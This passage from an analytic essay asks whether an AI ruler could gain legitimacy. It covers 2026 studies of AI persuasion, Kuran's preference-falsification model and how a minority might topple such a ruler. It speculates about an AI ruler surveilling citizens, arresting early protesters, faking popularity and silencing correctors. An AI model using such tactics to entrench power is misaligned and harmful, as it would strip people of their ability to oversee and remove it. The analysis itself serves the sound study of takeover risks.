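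The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

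The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's pace and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. An AI ruler with a good record could persuade people by describing that record truthfully, but it might persuade them just as well by lying.

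The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so an AI ruler that persuaded people to approve of it might not make them more obedient.

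Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

Covert persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

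Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla find this reassuring, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. An AI that ruled could require such conversations, for example in school or before paying a benefit, and repeat them before the effect wore off. Nobody knows how people would respond to years of this. They might be persuaded, or they might learn to feign agreement without listening.

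*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot also becomes less persuasive when people are told it intends to persuade them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson offers some protection. Citizens would know without being told that an AI ruler wanted their approval. A belief that humans should govern humans is also probably harder to shift than an opinion about one economic policy.

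Tadepalli sees no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has carried over into real politics, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that this power is hard to turn into real influence. But both are writing about countries where people can ignore a chatbot and hear from its critics.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI could strengthen Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it, but a later correction reversed the increase. An AI ruler that wanted false beliefs to last would therefore have a reason to silence anyone who might correct them. Under Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance won that way would do nothing to justify its power.

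### Support that could collapse

Even if 95% of people under an AI ruler said they approved of it, that figure might mean little. People sometimes engage in preference falsification, publicly expressing a political preference that they do not hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) models how this can make a hated government look secure until shortly before it falls.

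In the model, each person weighs the social rewards of joining a side against the discomfort of pretending. Someone sides openly with the opposition if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*S* is the share of people she expects to oppose the government openly, weighted by their influence. *x* is how far she privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1. *F* is the reward for supporting the opposition, and *f* is the reward for supporting the government. These rewards, such as friendship or a job, grow with each side's share of support. *N* is her satisfaction from being honest, which increases as her public position gets closer to her private one. She leaves out the benefits of a better government because her own choice will hardly affect which side wins.

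In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government openly, and this could continue indefinitely. If people came to expect 15% of the population to oppose it, too few would find it worth joining, and the opposition would shrink back to nothing. But if they expected slightly more than 20%, the government's strongest opponents would declare themselves, their numbers would encourage others, and eventually everyone would change sides, even if nobody's private opinion had changed.

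Iran is Kuran's most striking case. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

An AI ruler might be harder to surprise with a revolt. Preference falsification fooled the Shah as well as his subjects, but an AI that saw everyone's messages and purchases could probably better estimate what they really thought. It could then fix what was making people angry, or arrest the first few protesters. It could also discourage protest by exaggerating its popularity, since in Kuran's model people stay quiet as long as they think everyone else will. But citizens who knew it was reading their messages would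 have reason to pretend there too, which would make its estimates worse.

Researchers would find it even harder than the AI to measure how many people accepted its rule. In China they can still run list experiments, which hide each person's answer, but these would stop working if people believed that an AI could work out their answers anyway. The public would then have no reliable way to learn how many people accepted their ruler, even if nearly everyone did.

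### Whether a minority could remove an AI ruler

Revolutions have succeeded without most people taking part. Erica Chenoweth found that, from 1900 to 2006, no nonviolent campaign against a government failed once 3.5% of the population was actively involved, though later work identified a few exceptions. In Kuran's model, a small but influential share of the population can be enough. Bueno de Mesquita's *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (2010) shows how a violent vanguard might mobilise others by changing how widespread they believe opposition is.

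An AI that still needed human help would be vulnerable to opponents in key jobs. A few thousand engineers could refuse to repair its data centres or make its chips, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. These opponents would not need to show that the AI governed badly, because many people believe that humans should make the rules no matter how well an AI might do it. If that belief survived in private, a well-timed strike could reveal how common it was and set off the kind of collapse that Kuran describes.

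All of this depends on the ruler needing people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that AI could take away this check on governments. Strikes would also be useless if machines did the work. An AI that could spot a conspiracy among engineers would stop it early, and other people would never learn that the opposition existed. If the AI ruled the whole world, its opponents would have no country like France to go to in exile.

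The AI would isolate the resisters further by governing well. If it had ended hospital queues and halved infant deaths, many people would see an attack on its data centres as an attack on their own children. Some would report the attackers out of conviction, so the AI would need less surveillance.

A determined minority would probably have a good chance against an AI that depended on human workers and soldiers, but very little chance against one that did not. People's refusal to accept an AI ruler could therefore restrain it mainly in its early years, while it still needed their help. They would have to decide then whether to keep helping it, without knowing whether it would treat them the same way once it no longer needed them.
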